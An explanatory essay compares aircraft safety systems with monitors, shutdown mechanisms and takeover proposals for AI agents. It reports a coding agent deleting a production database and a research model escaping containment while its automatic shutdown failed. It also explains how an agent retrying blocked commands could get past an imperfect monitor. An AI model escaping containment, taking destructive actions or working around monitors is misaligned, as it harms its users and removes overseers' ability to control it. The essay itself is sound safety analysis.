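The safety trips on the X-62A stop an AI agent that is flying an aircraft, but most AI agents are language models that work on computers. They use tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment account, and choose their own steps towards a goal that a person has set. For them, last-moment intervention could mean two very different things.

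In the backstop proposal, an AI agent does the work and a simple automatic monitor stops it just before it does harm. In the takeover proposal, people do the work and an AI takes control when they can no longer respond in time. Auto GCAS resembles the backstop proposal because it is a simple monitor, and the takeover proposal because it overrides a person. But run-time assurance relies on a simple, verified system overruling a complicated one. The backstop proposal follows that design, while the takeover proposal reverses it by giving the power to override to the AI, which is the complicated system.

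### Six conditions

Auto GCAS benefits from several features of its task that other tasks may lack. The table compares it with the two proposals.

| Condition | Auto GCAS | Simple backstop behind an AI agent | AI that takes over from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harm that everyone agrees on and can measure | Hitting the ground | Yes for deleted data or stolen money; no for bad advice | Yes for fires and crashes; no for most political or economic crises |
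| A reliable forecast over seconds | Physics and a terrain map | Often missing, because one command can do all the harm | Good for some physical emergencies; poor where people's reactions matter |
| An escape known to be safe | Roll upright and pull up | Usually, since the monitor can refuse the command | Varies with the emergency |
| Brief authority, then a handback | A few seconds | Yes, since a refusal affects one command | Doubtful if the AI also decides when the emergency is over |
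| Rare false activations, at a tolerable cost | Three in about 1,000 hours in one test squadron | Depends on how narrow the rules are | Possibly very costly |
| A monitor with no aims of its own | A fixed calculation | Yes for written rules; less clear if the monitor is itself a language model | Hard to establish |

Aviation has not always met these conditions either. TCAS has no escape maneuver known to be safe near the ground, and MCAS repeatedly took control back from the pilots.

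### One command with no approach path

In July 2025, a coding agent used a single command to delete a production database, the live data that a running service depends on. When an aircraft dives, a monitor can track the available reaction time as it shrinks from ten seconds to five to one. A database stays intact until the deletion begins, so a monitor that watched only the data would detect nothing until the damage had started.

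Unlike an aircraft in flight, software can usually pause. A monitor between an AI agent and a database can hold a command for a minute, or overnight, while someone reviews it. The last moment to intervene is then always just before the command runs, so engineers do not have to choose how many seconds to allow.

Pausing an agent does not make it easy to decide whether to intervene. On the F-16, waiting helps to distinguish an alert pilot from an unconscious one, but a deletion command looks the same after ten seconds as it did at first. The command may be routine on a test copy and disastrous on live data, so the monitor needs information about which database it will affect and whether anyone wanted that database deleted.

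Predicting the effects of an AI agent's commands is also harder. The safe-set condition in run-time assurance requires the monitor to work out where each command would lead. For an aircraft, the monitor can calculate this from physics, but a coding agent can write a new program and run it. Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, implies that no general method can determine from the text of any given program whether it will ever do something such as delete a file.

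A monitor can more easily enforce limits on what the agent can access. If the agent's account has no permission to change the live database, then no program it runs under that account can delete the data, as long as the permission system works. This seems the closest software equivalent to a verified backup controller. It guarantees less than Auto GCAS is meant to, because an agent can still do harm with the permissions it has, for example by writing wrong but valid entries into a database it is supposed to update.

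### Creating time to intervene

Engineers can also make the action reversible, delay it, or carry it out in stages so that there is time to stop it.

| Kind of action | Example | What creates time | What remains at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Deleting files that the system keeps for 30 days | A recovery copy | Work that depends on the files before someone restores them |
| Can wait | A large payment | A holding period | Cases where the delay itself does harm |
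| Can go in stages | A change to every customer's record | A small first batch | The first batch |
| None of these | Publishing a password | Approval beforehand | Mistakes by the person who approves it |

Making a change in stages can greatly reduce the damage even if the checks between stages are imperfect. Suppose an agent makes a harmful change to 1 percent of records, then to 10 percent, then to all of them, with a check after each of the first two stages. If each check catches the problem 80 percent of the time, independently of the other, the change reaches every record in 4 percent of cases. The average damage is 6.4 percent of records, compared with 100 percent if the agent changes everything at once.

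If the second check misses everything the first one misses, the average rises to about 21 percent. This is a common-cause failure, like the navigation faults on the F-16. Backups have a similar weakness if the agent's account can delete them too, so they have to be kept outside the agent's reach, and someone has to test that they can be restored.

Some harms already have an approach path. An agent that wrongly sends out customers' records one at a time, or spends money in small amounts, does damage roughly in proportion to time:

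$$\text{damage} = \text{rate of harm} \times (\text{time to detect it} + \text{time to stop it})$$

A rate limit therefore helps even if the monitor gets no faster. If an agent can spend only $100 an hour and the monitor takes two hours to detect a problem, the loss is limited to about $200. Something like Auto GCAS makes sense for harms like these, because the monitor can let the agent work until the total harm approaches a limit and then stop it.

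Refusing a command is usually a safe escape because it leaves the system unchanged, but it may not be safe in the middle of a job. If an agent is moving records to a new database and has deleted the old ones before saving the copies, stopping it could lose the data. Many databases can group such steps so that either all of them take effect or none does. Outside a database there may be no such protection, and the monitor may need a prepared way to finish or reverse the job.

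### How many needless blocks are tolerable?

A monitor that checks every command faces the same problem as TCAS in busy airspace, because nearly all the commands it examines are harmless. Let $p$ be the share of commands that are harmful, $q$ the share of harmful commands that the monitor blocks, and $f$ the share of harmless commands that it blocks by mistake. Then

$$\text{needless blocks per harmful command stopped}=\frac{f(1-p)}{q\,p}$$

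If one command in 100,000 is harmful, a monitor that blocks 95 percent of harmful commands and 1 percent of harmless ones would block about 1,050 harmless commands for every harmful one it stopped. At two minutes each, a person would need 35 hours to review them.

Checking fewer commands is probably better. Suppose that only one command in 50 can change live data, and that these include all the harmful ones. One in 2,000 of these commands would then be harmful. A cruder monitor that checks only these commands and wrongly blocks 5 percent of the harmless ones would produce about 105 needless blocks for each harmful command it stops, which would take three and a half hours to review.

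Whether that is worthwhile depends on the potential harm. Three and a half hours is worth it to protect a company's only copy of its customer data, but not a folder of test files. Reviewers may also start approving requests out of habit without reading them, much as pilots ignored warnings that came too often, and the block would then offer no protection.

These figures are illustrative, and companies do not always publish the real ones. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of cases in which a model working inside the company had taken misaligned actions, meaning actions contrary to what its developers intended. The new system caught considerably more of these actions, and the company judged the ones it missed to be of low severity.

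Testing the monitor on past incidents provides useful evidence about known problems, as did the flights that recreated past F-16 crashes. It provides little evidence about new problems and cannot show how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work. A trial comparable to the replay of 100,000 TCAS encounters would also run the monitor on a large sample of normal jobs and count the needless blocks.

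A full safety argument is harder still. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any training run of its most advanced kind continues. It acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity appears at each level of capability. A simple backstop avoids part of this difficulty, since a rule against deleting live data does not become harder to verify as the model improves. But a more capable agent can do more with the commands it is allowed, so engineers have to keep checking that the rules cover the harms that matter.

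### Stopping a whole job within 35 seconds

A coarser backstop is to halt everything the agent is doing. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs that run models across the company's research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

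1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in the job.
2. If it finds a possible problem, it raises an alert or suspends the job, depending on the risk.
3. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
4. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not.

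The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the permission check temporarily stores answers, which can be out of date. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate. The system covers all research jobs on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to others.

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows why a company might want such a system. An internal research model reached beyond its restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

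If the alert had triggered a working 35-second stop, the job would have ended in under 16 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Making the stop instant would shorten that total by less than 4 percent, because almost all of it is the time taken to detect the problem. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Automatic stopping removes the wait for a person, but the alert still has to come quickly.

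Thirty-five seconds is also a long time for software. An agent that issues a command every two seconds could issue 17 more before the stop takes effect, and any one of them could delete a database. Stopping the model's output doesn't necessarily stop a program it has already started on another machine. So a halt system is good at ending a long-running problem but cannot replace a check on individual commands.

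Control Room and Auto GCAS handle their own failures in opposite ways. When Auto GCAS loses reliable data, it goes into standby and the pilot flies on without its protection. When Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs that depend on it get no more output until it works again. Both choices seem right, because an aircraft has to keep flying, whereas a research job can stop with the loss of some time and computing. An agent that controls a hospital's ventilation would be more like the aircraft, so its designers would need a simpler controller that could take over.

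The halt is only one of several safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out layers for each stage of a model's life: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. As in aviation, the last layer is needed less often if the others work.

### Requiring models to accept shutdown

Microsoft has drafted rules for how the models themselves should behave. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page draft meant to guide the company's model development from 2027. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used it in training.

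The requirement to fail the task matters because a blocked agent may try something else. Suppose a monitor misses 5 percent of harmful commands, and an agent that is only trying to finish its job submits ten versions of the same command. If each version has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent, compared with 5 percent if the agent stops after the first refusal.

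A rule that the model has to follow is weaker than a stop that works without its cooperation. A correct TCAS command has no effect if the crew does not follow it. Control Room withholds the output whatever the model would do, so it doesn't depend on how well training has worked. Both the rule and the stop are worth having, because a model that accepts interruption should trigger the stop less often.

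### The case for an AI that takes over

The takeover proposal is closer to a public dispute about how much authority people should give to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in a February interview that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. Amodei and others reason that if AI has proved better than people at averting disasters, keeping it from taking control would be irrational and perhaps wrong. Supporters argue that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, or not at all.

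The F-16's record supports part of this argument. Six warning systems did not reduce its ground collisions, and a pilot who has passed out cannot respond to any warning. When nobody else can act, a crash may be certain without automatic control. Some emergencies outside aviation, such as a fault spreading through a power grid, also develop faster than people can react.

But the self-driving argument supports replacing the driver for the whole journey, not only at the last moment. The record of Auto GCAS is evidence for briefly giving an automatic system control when a person has failed to act, but it isn't evidence about who should have control the rest of the time.

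Waiting until the last moment also has a drawback, which depends on how quickly the emergency unfolds. Suppose that people avert 95 percent of disasters if they have 60 seconds, 80 percent if they have 20 and 30 percent if they have five. An AI that takes over at once does better than people in each case. An AI that waits until the last second can still avert 60 percent of the disasters that people have failed to prevent.

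| Time available | People alone | AI takes over at once | People first, AI in the last second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| 20 s | 80% | 97% | 92% |
| 5 s | 30% | 90% | 72% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold more widely. In the slow emergency, waiting to take over results in one fewer success per 100 cases, and the AI takes over in only five of them. In the fast emergency, waiting results in 18 fewer successes per 100. The case for early takeover is therefore strongest when people have almost no time to act. When people are usually competent, intervening late still provides most of the benefit.

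The comparison leaves out false alarms, which strengthen the case for waiting. If only one alarm in 100 is real, an AI that acts immediately will take control unnecessarily 99 times for every 100 alarms.

### Who decides that people no longer can?

Engineers used test dives to set Auto GCAS's time limit in advance, so the system does not assess the pilot. A general-purpose AI would have to judge whether people could still respond, often with no comparable experiment to rely on.

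Inaction is hard to interpret. An operator who ignores an alarm may be unconscious or may have recognised it as false. Officials who spend an hour arguing about whether to evacuate a town may look unable to decide, but such debate is part of their job. An AI that treated slow deliberation as incapacity would take over when people most need to deliberate.

Under LeClair and colleagues' standard for light aircraft, a system should step in only when an average pilot would be no more likely to succeed. This standard would also restrict AI less as the AI improved. For Auto GCAS it gives a late trigger, because an alert pilot with plenty of time is at least as reliable as the software. But in the table above, the AI does better than people even with 60 seconds left, so the standard would let it take over immediately. If an AI outperformed people at everything, the standard would put it in control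 all the time.

A rule based on human inability avoids this. For example, the AI could be allowed to act only when people's own chance of averting the harm had fallen below 5 percent, however good the AI was. The results would sometimes be worse, since people would keep control of emergencies that the AI could handle better. Amodei seems to accept worse results like these in some areas. According to Mills, he expects that people will often want to "stay in charge", including of some decisions that AI would make better.

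Even a fixed threshold could come to cover more cases if people's abilities decline. Pilots who let the autopilot fly get less practice, and the same could happen to grid operators or doctors. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five to 20 years people will no longer understand the financial, political and scientific systems around them. There would then be more emergencies that people really could not respond to, partly because they had relied on AI.

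Competition could have the same effect. According to Mills, Amodei has argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. One side's automation would then make the other side's human decisions too slow, which would justify more automation. Pilots avoiding the ground don't face this feedback, because terrain has no automation that could shorten their time to react.

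Critics quoted by Mills call handing decisions to AI a slippery slope towards forfeiting free will. This objection is weak on its own, since Auto GCAS has been in service for 12 years without taking over the rest of the flight. It is stronger when something can shift the limit on when the system intervenes, such as a standard that compares the AI's performance with a person's, the loss of human skills or an arms race. The F-16's limit has not shifted because it depends on the physics of a pull-up and a fixed time threshold, neither of which loosens as the software improves.

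People would also find it hard to tell whether an AI's takeover had been necessary. After an F-16 recovery, engineers can calculate that the aircraft was less than a second from the point of no return. If an AI closed a stock exchange to prevent a crash it expected within two days, nobody could check what would have happened otherwise. The AI could record each intervention as a success, and people would have little evidence to correct it with.

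### Limits that people set in advance

A designer could fix many of these problems by letting people choose the trigger, the permitted escapes and the time limit beforehand. The system would return control after, for example, ten minutes unless a named official extended the limit, and people could disconnect the system at any time. This design would nearly meet aviation's conditions.

A fixed rule might remove the need for an advanced AI. Protective relays, for example, already use simple measurements to disconnect faulty power lines in a fraction of a second. This is a serious difficulty for the takeover proposal, because the proposal is safest where a fixed rule is enough, while an advanced AI would add most where nobody can write the rule in advance.

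A reasonable compromise is to use AI to recognise the danger and keep the response simple and fixed in advance. A learned system might detect a person in front of a vehicle much better than a hand-written rule could, and the response would still be to brake. False detections would remain a problem, but they would only cause unnecessary braking, which engineers can study and test.

### Completing a task and governing

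Amodei rejected Mills's account the day it appeared. Castro reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also said automation might need to slow or stop in some circumstances, including when AI helps build its successors without adequate human supervision. Axios, which published Mills's report, stood by it.

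The two accounts are less contradictory than they seem. Amodei's on-the-record interview remarks about life-critical decisions are compatible with his opposition to AI government. The report also claims, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees have come to agree that authority should be handed to superintelligent systems. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

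Rival executives use stronger language. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei replied that all the companies are building products that automate increasingly complex work, so they disagree about where to set the limits. He has a point, because a company can commit to human control in general without deciding whether a system may act in an emergency when nobody responds.

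His distinction helps with simple emergencies. Landing a light aircraft after the pilot collapses is a task, since everyone aboard wants the same thing and the job ends once the plane has landed. The distinction helps less when the intervention harms some people to protect others. Suppose an AI has seconds to prevent a regional blackout and can do so only by cutting off one district. Balancing the grid is still a task, but it now depends on a public decision about which district loses power. A regulator can make that decision beforehand by ranking the districts and protecting the hospitals, and the AI can then carry it out. Without such a ranking, the AI would be making the decision itself, even if it returned control a minute later.
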